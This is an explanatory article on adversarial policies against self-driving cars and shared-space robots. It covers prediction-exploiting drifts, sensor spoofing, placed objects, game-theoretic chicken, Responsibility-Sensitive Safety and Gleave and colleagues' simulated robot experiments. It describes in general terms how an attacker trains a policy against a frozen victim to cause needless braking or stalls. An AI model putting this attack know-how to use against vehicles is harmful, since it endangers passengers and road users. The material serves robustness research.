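# Adversarial Policies Against Self-Driving Cars and Other Robots That Share Space

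## How another road user can mislead a self-driving car

A self-driving car chooses its speed and path partly by forecasting what the people and vehicles around it will do next. Those forecasts are sometimes wrong, and a road user who has learned when they go wrong can influence the car just by how they move. An adversarial policy is a way of behaving that someone has found, by search or training, to make one particular machine, called the victim, fail. The adversary is the car, pedestrian or robot that the attacker controls. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect with simulated humanoid robots and pointed to self-driving cars as one place it could arise.

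For vehicles on real roads, this raises several questions. How can another road user's movements alone mislead a vehicle whose sensors are working properly? How much would better sensors help? What would a company or regulator have to test before calling a vehicle safe among people who may want it to fail?

For example, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) is travelling at a steady speed on a motorway when a car slightly ahead in the lane to its right drifts towards the dividing line and back without leaving its lane. The robotaxi's software predicts a lane change and brakes hard to make room, with a lorry close behind. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, with the attacking car alongside the self-driving car, and reproduces it in a driving simulator.

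### One moment in the driving stack

The driving stack is all the software between the sensors and the wheels. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe its classical form as a sequence of separate modules. Information about the drifting car passes through all of them.

The robotaxi first senses its surroundings with three kinds of sensor, which Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to capture the shape of the scene, cameras capture text and colour, such as signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. The software also works out where the robotaxi is, often using a detailed map. Perception then turns the readings into a list of objects with positions, sizes, headings and speeds, and links each object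 from one moment to the next, which builds a history of the drifting car's movement. Prediction uses the last few seconds of that history to estimate where the car will be over the next few, and updates the estimate at a fixed interval. In planning, one layer chooses a broad option, such as cruising, yielding or changing lane, and a lower layer draws the exact path. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

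Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, write the two middle steps compactly. Let X stand for the recent states of all nearby road users and X⁰ for their states right now. Then

Y = M_pred(X) and P = M_plan(X⁰, Y),

where Y is the set of predicted paths and P is the robotaxi's own plan. Y is the one quantity here that no instrument can measure, because it lies in the future. In the example X is accurate, Y is wrong, and P is a reasonable answer to Y: if the car really were moving over, braking would be right. The error can also run the other way. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks* is the start of the title of a 2025 paper on that reverse case, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), in which a car on a collision course moves so that the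 victim's software forecasts a harmless path.

Many newer vehicles instead use an end-to-end model, a single learned model that turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands. Engineers train the whole model together, so training on a mistake in the final driving adjusts every stage, including the processing of raw images. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, as such a system, with a single network replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Waymo's system differs from Tesla's less than many people suppose, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that learns end to end but still produces explicit objects and explicit predictions of other road users. A survey, *Planning-Oriented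 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and stresses that these systems still have structure, organised around the final driving behaviour.

An end-to-end model may never explicitly predict that "the car on the right will change lanes". It still has to react to that car's movement, and it learned how from traffic in which a drift often came before a lane change. There is no obvious reason to expect it to be immune to a misleading drift, and engineers might find the failure harder to locate in the logs. Waymo also runs a separate onboard check that can block a proposed path if it breaks physical limits or traffic law or risks a collision. Whether such a check would stop a needless hard brake depends on how much weight it gives to following traffic, because the braking mainly endangers whoever is behind.

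### Policies, observations and rewards

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns an observation into an action. The observation is the information the machine has at that moment. For a driving policy, this is the sensor readings or the list of tracked objects that the perception software has made from them. The driving policy in the example turns "car on the right, drifting left" into "brake". A policy may be a trained network, hand-written code or a mixture, and an adversary can exploit any of these. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found ways to make driving software stop unnecessarily by exploiting flaws in its hand-written decision code.

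Developers commonly train a driving policy in two stages, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain. They start with imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. This makes it competent in common traffic but gives it little exposure to rare events. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, usually in simulation. Actions receive rewards or penalties, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards the actions that were rewarded more.

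An attacker can use the same method with a different reward. Put a simulated adversary beside a copy of the victim, reward it whenever the victim brakes without cause, and run a great many attempts. Nobody has to understand why a particular drift works. Gleave and colleagues point out what makes the search manageable: developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A frozen victim does not adapt to the adversary. If T(s, a, v) gives the next state of the world after state s, adversary's action a and victim's action v, then a fixed victim policy π turns it into

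T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(· | s),

and the victim has become part of the environment, much like the road surface. What began as a contest between two players is now a learning problem for one.

### Four ways to produce the same needless stop

In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) separate attacks that tamper with what a policy observes from attacks that work through another road user's behaviour. A finer division is useful for vehicles because the methods require very different things of the attacker. Each of the four methods below can make a robotaxi brake for a car that is not going to enter its path.

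An attacker who has broken into the vehicle's computer can alter its data, by shifting the stored positions of the neighbouring car or changing pixels in the camera image. The altered data is an adversarial example, which is any input built to make a model err. *AD$^2$* (2026) examines this sort of altered camera input against end-to-end driving models. The scenario is weak because it assumes the attacker has access to the car's computer. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, notes that other drivers have only limited influence over a car's camera image and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

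Sensor spoofing sends false signals to a sensor without tampering with the car's computer. Equipment near the road can answer a lidar's pulses with counterfeit ones, so that the lidar reports a car that isn't there. (Jamming, a cruder attack, degrades the readings or blinds the sensor, according to the definition in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* by Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022).) In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced how such a ghost car leads to needless braking. They found that faking an object directly in front of a modern lidar remains difficult, but a more distant ghost that appears to be moving may be enough, because the prediction step extends its motion into the victim's path. The equipment is an obstacle for attackers, and Lou and colleagues call these attacks costly and conspicuous.

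Researchers placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car, and a passing test vehicle braked because it predicted that the parked car would pull out. The lidar detected only real objects, but the perception system misjudged the parked car's outline from one moment to the next, and the prediction system interpreted these errors as motion. Printed patterns can similarly mislead cameras, and not only on roads. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes earlier work in which small drones carried such patterns into another drone's field of view.

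The drifting car misleads the robotaxi only by how it moves. Its driver doesn't touch the robotaxi, emit a signal or put anything on the road. The robotaxi receives a natural observation, meaning sensor input produced by real objects and movements. A recording would show that its camera, lidar and radar agreed with one another and measured the car's movement correctly. A sharper sensor would only have measured the drift more precisely, because the robotaxi's mistake was in predicting where the car would go from where it had been. To keep the movement plausible, Zhang, Hu and colleagues allowed only paths that a real car could follow and that looked like normal driving.

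Lou and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical. They argue that a driver can hardly follow a computed path exactly, and that such paths assume the victim travels at a certain speed. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested, in their 2022 paper, that software could steer the attacking car. The difficulty of following the path therefore seems serious for a human driver but less so for software, while the assumption about the victim's speed is a problem for both.

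Placing and behaving overlap, since a pedestrian who stands still at a kerb is doing both. Wan and colleagues group boxes, parked bicycles and attacker-driven cars together as ordinary road objects. In one of their simulations, the self-driving car gave up a necessary lane change only because another car was following it.

### What the attacker has to know

During the attack, the adversary only needs to be on the road. Finding the right movement beforehand requires either repeated trials against the victim or a copy of its software. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes these two situations by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internal workings, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.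 Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

With white-box access, an attacker can calculate which small change to the drift would worsen the forecast most. Such access is easy to get when the driving software is open source. For other software, Lou and colleagues mention deceiving the manufacturer's engineers or taking apart an identical vehicle. A black-box attacker has to try movements and keep those that work. The adversaries of Gleave and colleagues had unlimited attempts, which is practical in a simulator. Against a real robotaxi, each attempt requires driving in traffic, the attacker sees only the vehicle's outward behavior, and the company may change the software in the meantime. NIST also lists an indirect method, in which the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and then uses it on the real target, hoping that both share the weakness.

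The kind of test matters as much as the attacker's access. Waymo compares replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, because the other cars move but do not react to the vehicle. A replay can show that the drifting car produces a false forecast, but not whether the lorry behind stops in time, or whether the adversary can keep up the deception once the robotaxi has slowed and the distances have changed. Answering those questions takes a closed-loop test, in which the victim's actions change what happens next. Zhang and colleagues similarly note in their sensor survey that fooling one component does not guarantee harm from the whole vehicle. As late as February 2026, *AD²* described the robustness of end-to-end driving in closed-loop tests as having "received very limited investigation".

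### Who might do it, and why it matters when nobody does

The motives in the research literature are mostly commercial and political. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm could gain from making a competitor's service look unreliable, and they compare blocked streets to attacks that knock websites offline, which people carry out for money or for a cause. Lou and colleagues add deliberate harm to a particular person. One can also imagine a vandal who enjoys the sight of a stalled robotaxi, a protester who wants a row of them across a junction, or a fraudster who wants a collision with a vehicle whose owner can pay. An attacker may also want something other than a stop or a crash. *Beyond Crash* describes an attacking vehicle that drives realistically while gradually drawing a camera-based self-driving car away from its intended route.

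Some people who exploit cautious vehicles would not think of themselves as attackers. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers had "bullied" their automated cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of their caution. One company's automated car could conceivably learn to exploit another company's robotaxi in the same way. If developers reward the car for quick progress in simulated traffic that includes a good model of the robotaxi, it may well learn that drifting slightly makes the robotaxi yield, even if no engineer intended it.

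A self-driving car can also mispredict another vehicle's motion when no adversary is present. On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, a Waymo robotaxi struck a pickup truck that was under tow, and a second Waymo then struck the same pickup, as Tech Brew (2024) reported. Waymo (2024) concluded that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup sat at a persistent angle to the tow truck. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the same defect. Waymo began sending out a correction nine days after the collisions. Unlike an individual human driver's weakness, a software flaw is present in every car running that software, as the second collision illustrates.

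The drifting car can also appear in ordinary traffic. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that a small share of normal trajectories show the same changes of speed as their adversarial ones, so a driver glancing at a phone might produce the effect by accident. Good average performance is little evidence of how a system handles such cases because, as Gleave observes, a system can perform well on average and extremely poorly in the worst case. According to Wan and colleagues, an attacker can cause the same unnecessary stop repeatedly and choose where it happens, such as on a motorway exit or outside a fire station.

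Some crashes that an adversary can cause reveal no flaw in the victim. If the neighbouring car swerves into the robotaxi's side, no driver could have prevented the collision. Liu and colleagues penalise their simulated attackers for aggressive moves to keep such collisions from dominating the search results. The useful results are avoidable failures, which a competent, attentive driver in the victim's place would have prevented. Braking hard for a car that drifts but never leaves its lane is an avoidable failure, because such a driver would have watched the drift, perhaps slowed slightly, and carried on.

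## What theory says about driving among hostile road users

An attacker who trains against a frozen copy of a driving policy is working on one side of a two-player Markov game. This is a model of two players who act at the same time, again and again, in a world that changes with what they do. Gleave and colleagues set up their attack this way. In slightly simplified notation, the game is

M = (S, (A, V), T, (R, R_v)).

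S is the set of possible states of the world, and A and V are the sets of actions available to the adversary and the victim. T(s, a, v) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action v in state s. R(s, a, v, s′) is the adversary's reward for that step, and R_v is the victim's. In the motorway example, the state includes the positions and speeds of the robotaxi, the drifting car and the lorry. The adversary's actions are small changes to steering and throttle. R could be 1 for each needless hard brake and 0 otherwise.

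While both players can adapt, the best drift depends on the robotaxi's response and the best response depends on the drift. Freezing the victim's policy π breaks that circle: the victim becomes part of the environment, with the transitions T′(s, a) given earlier. The attacker's reward absorbs the victim in the same way:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, v, s′), with v drawn from π(· | s).

What remains is a Markov decision process, the one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning solves. The attacker looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

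R′(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R′(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R′(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …,

where the subscripts count time steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The victim's reward R_v has dropped out. The attacker doesn't need to know what the developers wanted the car to achieve, only how it behaves.

If the states and actions are finite, a one-player problem of this kind always has a best policy that never needs to randomise or bluff, but that policy can be hard to find. Even an attacker with a perfect model of vehicle physics does not know T′, because it depends on the victim's unknown policy, so Gleave and colleagues have the adversary learn by trial. The reduction also requires the victim's action to depend only on the state s. If driving software uses the last few seconds of a nearby road user's movement, s must include those seconds, along with anything else the software remembers.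 An attacker on a real road sees only part of that. A search may therefore find nothing because it was poor, so developers who run one on their own software should not treat that result as proof that no adversarial policy exists.

### Why a good driving policy can still be exploitable

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Write u(σ, π) for the adversary's expected total reward when it plays σ against the victim's π, and u* for its reward at equilibrium, called the value of the game. If π* is the victim's equilibrium policy, then no σ earns more than u* against it. An adversary with a better reply would switch to it, and the pair would not have been an equilibrium. The exploitability of any other policy is the extra amount that its worst opponent can win:

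e(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − u*.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of exploitability. Someone who plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. They can still lose individual rounds, but no opponent can beat them on average. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each loses an average of 0.1 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper. Training does not always bring exploitability to zero. Gleave and colleagues' robots had trained by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, and still lost to adversaries.

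Driving is mostly not zero-sum, because both drivers want to avoid a crash and get home. Gleave and colleagues confined their experiments to zero-sum games for this reason, noting that in collaborative games like driving "even the optimal policy may be exploitable". For example, suppose that a robotaxi and a merging car will crash if both hold their speed, and that whichever gives way loses two seconds. If the other driver always pushes in, the robotaxi does best to give way, and if the robotaxi always gives way, the other driver does best to push in. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium in which the robotaxi loses two seconds every time. In a second equilibrium, the roles are reversed. We can therefore predict little about how well a policy will do from knowing that it belongs to an equilibrium, because the result depends on which equilibrium the other road users play.

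Developers could try to recover the zero-sum guarantee by treating everyone on the road as an opponent who wants the robotaxi to crash, but the guarantee would have no practical use. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car with other cars on every side. Nothing the car does can ensure that none of them will hit it. Any motorway with more than two lanes produces this situation, so a car that had to avoid it would have to stay parked, and an attacker who only wanted to stop the car would have succeeded.

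### The pedestrian's game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must either swerve or hold course. A pedestrian at the kerb can play a version of it against an approaching car. Say that stepping out gains the pedestrian 1 if the car stops and loses 1,000 if it does not, while waiting is worth 0. If q is the chance that the car does not stop, stepping out is worth

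(1 − q) × 1 − q × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001q,

which is positive whenever q is below 1 in 1,001.

Any credibly safe car meets that condition when it has room to stop. If people stepped out in front of a fleet 10,000 times a day and the cars failed to stop once in 1,001 times, the fleet would hit about ten people a day. In general, the threshold is g/(g + L) for a gain g and a loss L, so a pedestrian who puts the loss at a million times the gain will step out only if they believe the car will fail less than about once in a million times. No policy can stop a car in time for someone who steps out directly in front of it, so the argument applies only to people who leave the car enough room. An adversary who wants to stay alive will do that.

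*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models jaywalking as a game in which the pedestrian first chooses whether to cross, and the car then chooses whether to brake or keep going. The pedestrian's payoff for crossing is the time the car needs to arrive minus the time needed to cross, about 2.67 seconds in the paper's example. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move and working back. If a car that puts safety first will always brake for someone already in the road, the pedestrian knows before leaving the kerb that the car will brake. A human driver may have the same preferences, but the pedestrian cannot be sure that the driver is looking.

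Millard-Ball (2018) considered what this could mean for cities in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, first published online in October 2016. He objected that earlier analyses had ignored the strategic side of traffic. According to The Register's (2016) summary of his reasoning, pedestrians hold back because they know human drivers may run them over, but they know, or will soon discover, that automated cars will give way to them. As automated cars become more common, they could therefore become less attractive in cities, because they would be slow. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a short version for the planning website Planetizen, he described two ways planners might respond. They could keep traffic moving by removing crossings, fencing off the pavement and policing jaywalkers, or they could accept the change and give more streets to people on foot.

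Millard-Ball was writing about ordinary pedestrians, who would welcome much of what he foresaw. His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people stay on the pavement because of danger. Law, habit and manners presumably keep some of them there too. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) models one such influence with a psychological game, in which payoffs depend partly on what the players expect and feel. As the pedestrian becomes more uneasy about crossing, the equilibria in which the pedestrian sometimes crosses disappear, until only waiting is left. Uneasiness could keep most of the public from stepping in front of a robotaxi, but it is unlikely to deter someone who has come out to stop one.

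*Expectation vs. Reality* also models a cyclist at a junction who may be facing either a risk-averse automated car or a human driver, who is more likely to be distracted. To see why the mix of traffic matters, suppose that in the chicken example human drivers fail to stop once in 200 times and automated cars always stop. If every car has a human driver, stepping out is a bad bet. It becomes a good bet once automated cars make up more than about four-fifths of the traffic, because the average risk then falls below 1 in 1,001. Until then, people's fear of human drivers also protects automated cars, provided that nobody can tell the two apart, but a robotaxi with a rack of sensors on its roof is easy to recognize.

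### Threatening pedestrians a little

Game theory does offer the car a strategy, which is to drive on occasionally when it could have stopped. Suppose the car and a pedestrian choose at the same moment whether to go or yield. Each gains 1 by going while the other yields, gets 0 by yielding, and loses 1,000 if both go. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each goes with probability 1 in 1,001, which leaves the other indifferent between going and yielding. Two players following this strategy would collide about once in a million meetings, but a pedestrian who always stepped out would be hit once in 1,001, and a regulator seems very unlikely to approve such a policy.

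Sequential Chicken, a model by Fox and colleagues that *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) reviews, spreads the threat over many small decisions. It divides both paths into boxes that count down to the point where they cross. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian each advance one box (slow) or two (fast). If y and x are the boxes that the car and the pedestrian have left at turn t, the value of the position is the equilibrium value of a small game:

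value(y, x, t) = equilibrium of the 2 × 2 game with entries value(y − a, x − b, t + 1), where a and b are each 1 or 2.

A computer solves this by working back from the end, where the players have either passed or collided. Everything is measured in seconds, so U_crash, the penalty for a collision, is the delay a player would accept to avoid one. At equilibrium, each player becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but is never certain to.

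*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the model with a real vehicle. The researchers hope that the threat need not involve injury, because people dislike a vehicle coming close, and many small discomforts might have the same effect as a rare collision. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle carrying a safety passenger who could cut its power at any moment. For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second and made the volunteers walk in small steps, one foot to a tile, at less than a third of their normal pace. The pedestrians won 57% of the contested situations. The proportion who had yielded rose from about zero at four metres to nearly everyone at the crossing point, close to the model's curve.

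The best-fitting U_crash was three seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions for a real collision, and suggest that the volunteers may have been avoiding light contact with the vehicle or trusting the passenger to prevent harm. With a penalty that small, the experiment supports the form of the model much better than the claim that a car could deter people on a street. The passenger made three emergency stops, and all three volunteers said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three people are little evidence, but they behaved as the chicken argument predicts people will when they believe a vehicle will always stop.

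Sequential Chicken is also limited as a model of adversaries because it assumes both players have the same preferences, to get past quickly and to avoid each other. Someone who steps out to delay the car benefits from the time it loses. That person therefore loses little by waiting, and the car would have to threaten something worse than discomfort to make them move.

### The freezing robot problem

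Soni and Fox describe their model as a solution to the freezing robot problem, by which they mean a robot that stalls because people have learned that it always yields. The term originally described a failure that can happen even when people have learned nothing about the robot. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied robots moving through crowds and found that, beyond a certain level of complexity, existing planners classified every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, even though a person could walk through the same crowd.

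Uncertainty is part of the cause. A planner that forecasts each person separately predicts a region where that person might be, and the region grows the further ahead the planner looks. In a dense crowd, these regions soon cover all the free space. Better forecasting would shrink them, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not solve the problem. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that treats everyone's path as fixed never considers a gap that would open once the robot moved towards it.

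Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built a model that forecasts people's movements by assuming that they and the robot will cooperate to avoid collisions. A robot with such a model can edge forward and expect someone to step aside. This is probably an improvement for a car among ordinary pedestrians. But an adversary can exploit the robot's expectation by appearing about to make room and then staying put, which forces the robot to stop. The cooperative model therefore removes the freezes that crowds cause, but a determined person can still make the robot freeze.

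### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, asked what would guarantee that it never causes one. Their answer, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It rests on five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where you can't see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

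The first rule leads to a minimum gap between a car and the one ahead:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead) ]₊.

Here v_r is the rear car's speed, v_f is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_own or harder, while the front car brakes at b_lead at most. The brackets [ ]₊ mean that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

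Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of at most 2 m/s², the rear car's braking at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car's at 8 m/s² or less. The gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres,

or about two seconds of travel.

When the gap is smaller than d_min, RSS calls the situation dangerous and prescribes a proper response. After the response time, the rear car must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped it must not set off. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. The rear car starts from a safe situation, so any collision must come after a moment when the gap first became too small. At that moment the gap was still just large enough for the proper response to work, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting anything, and the argument repeats from there. Shalev-Shwartz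 and his co-authors extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and prove that there are no collisions if everybody follows the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the model in a theorem prover and proves the absence of collisions, though only along the direction of travel.

The safety guarantee depends on assumptions about other road users. In the simplest version, the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than b_lead. If it does either, the proof fails and the cars may crash. Developers can guard against harder braking by raising b_lead, but the car behind must then keep a longer gap. In the worked example, the gap grows to 45.4 metres if the front car might brake at 10 m/s², and to 65.4 metres if it could stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the longer gap because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulation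 to set such values, and a later standard, IEEE 2846, deals with assumptions of this kind. The guarantee also covers only the car's decisions and assumes that its sensors and software work correctly. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, likewise promises safety when all road users comply, which an adversary may not do.

RSS would handle the drifting car from the motorway example fairly well. The robotaxi is holding its lane, so its basic duty is only to avoid moving sideways towards the other car, and the other driver must stop drifting. RSS requires hard braking only if the drift continues into the robotaxi's path. But RSS mostly limits how aggressively a car may drive. It doesn't stop a planner from braking moderately in response to a false forecast, so a vehicle can follow every rule and still be easy to delay.

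### What a cut-in costs, and what a pedestrian costs

Suppose an adversary, also travelling at 20 m/s, cuts in 20 metres ahead of the robotaxi. The gap is now about half of what the formula requires. Under RSS the adversary is at fault, but the fifth rule still obliges the robotaxi to get out of danger if it safely can. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the car brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped.

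If the robotaxi holds its speed for the half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it must brake for just under 0.9 seconds. By then it has slowed to about 16.5 m/s, and it has the 21.6-metre gap required at that speed. It can return to 20 m/s only as the gap opens to 40.4 metres. It ends up 20.4 metres behind where it would have been, a loss of about one second.

Each further cut-in delays the robotaxi by about another second. To repeat the manoeuvre, the adversary has to leave the lane, drop back and move in again, or bring other drivers. Ten cut-ins would delay a passenger by about ten seconds, though they would also make the ride unpleasant and put the robotaxi at risk from anyone following closely. An adversary who cuts in and then slows to a halt can cause a longer delay, at least until the robotaxi finds a way round, but must also sit in the blocked lane with a visible number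 plate.

A pedestrian standing in front of the car is in a much stronger position. RSS gives pedestrians their own parameters. With a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², a person standing in a residential street needs a clear circle about 50 centimetres in radius, and the car must always be able to stop outside it. If a stationary car's only way forward leads through that circle, it is not allowed to move. The person can block the car for as long as they are willing to stand there, and loses only time by doing so. Even if the car has right of way, the third rule requires it to brake for anyone who entered the road at a safe distance. People have since held up robotaxis on real streets in this way.

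### When a failure counts against the car

None of these delays is a collision, and a collision alone proves no flaw, since an attacker can always ram the car. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) calls it neither meaningful nor possible to avoid every situation in which others could cause a collision. To test whether a failure was avoidable, let C(σ, π) be the harm or delay that results when the adversary plays σ against driving policy π, and let π_ref be a competent, attentive reference driver with the same vehicle and the same view of the road. The quantity of interest is

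C(σ, π) − C(σ, π_ref).

This difference is about zero for ramming, because the reference driver would be hit too. It is large for a drift that makes the robotaxi brake hard but wouldn't disturb the reference driver. Training an adversary on the difference therefore rewards it for finding mistakes rather than for violence. The reference driver is hard to specify, though, and its reaction time and caution decide many close cases.

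Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, used fault under RSS as a substitute. Their simulated attacker mostly earns 1 point when the victim causes a crash without trying the obvious escape, such as braking hard or abandoning a lane change. It earns half a point if the victim tried and crashed anyway, and it loses points if another car was to blame. The attacker can also score by luring the victim into a third car. To keep the task manageable, the researchers judged fault from the moment just before impact, so a rear-end crash within a lane counts against the car behind, even if the car in front had only just cut in. Under the full version of RSS, fault is judged from the moment the situation became dangerous, so the driver who cut in would be to blame.

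Even under the full rules, a car may not be at fault for a crash it could have avoided. If the robotaxi brakes needlessly and the lorry behind runs into it, the lorry driver may be at fault for following too closely, yet an attentive driver in the robotaxi would have prevented the crash by not braking. The pedestrian who blocks the road is a harder case. A competent human driver would also stop, so stopping is not an avoidable failure, although staying put after a safe way round had opened would be. But the pedestrian might never have stepped out in front of a human driver, whose reaction was less certain. A test that puts the reference driver into an encounter already under way cannot detect that difference, because the weakness comes from what people had already learned to expect from the car.

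## Experiments with simulated robots and robot teams

A policy can be exploitable in theory even if no one can find the behaviour that exploits it. Gleave and colleagues searched for exploitative behaviour in four two-player games set in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed robots. They attacked players that another research team had trained and released. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finishing line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

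Each player observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The simulator supplies these numbers directly, so an adversary has no camera or lidar to fool. The victims had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained against a frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Its reward depended only on the outcome, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

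### A blocker that never stands up

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary wins 86% of games without ever standing up, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend also stays on the ground. These failures are avoidable, since a competent runner would run past an opponent lying down.

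In Sumo Humans, a player who falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than the released players did. Similarly trained victims can therefore differ considerably in vulnerability. This variation matters when interpreting the 86% figure from You Shall Not Pass, because the released collection contained only one runner for that game, and the figure is for the best of five adversaries trained against it.

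Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims would fail against any opponent that behaved strangely, using one that moved at random and a limp one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, so strangeness alone does not explain the adversary's success there. In Kick and Defend, though, these opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games. The kicker therefore has weaknesses that the adversary did not create, which makes the results from that game harder to interpret.

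### Hiding the adversary from the victim

In the most informative test, Gleave and colleagues stopped the victim from seeing its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the victim's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else, so the opponent's body was still in the arena and could get in the way.

| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
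|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner, which cannot see its opponent, does worse than an unmasked runner against a normal blocker but wins 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary's body is just as much of an obstacle whether or not the runner is masked, so nearly all of the adversary's success must come from what the runner sees. The other games showed a similar trend.

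The masked runner has the same body and training as the normal runner, so it can also serve as the competent reference driver in the earlier avoidability test. The adversary wins 86% of games against the normal runner and 1% against the masked runner, so about 85 of those 86 percentage points are failures the normal runner could have avoided.

The trained runner evidently could not ignore information it didn't need, whereas an ideal reasoner can, and so never does worse for having more. These players also can't be ranked from best to worst. The normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the normal runner, which does slightly better than even against the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues urge caution about the assumption, common in self-play, that a policy which beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Masking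 isn't a remedy, because a runner that can't see its opponent loses more often to ordinary blockers, and a car that ignored its neighbours would hit them.

### How many numbers the adversary controls

The adversary did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues had expected this because they hypothesized that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The victim observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions and 15 for an ant's. The comparison is weak evidence for the hypothesis because the two bodies differ in other ways, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to confuse into falling over than a two-legged one.

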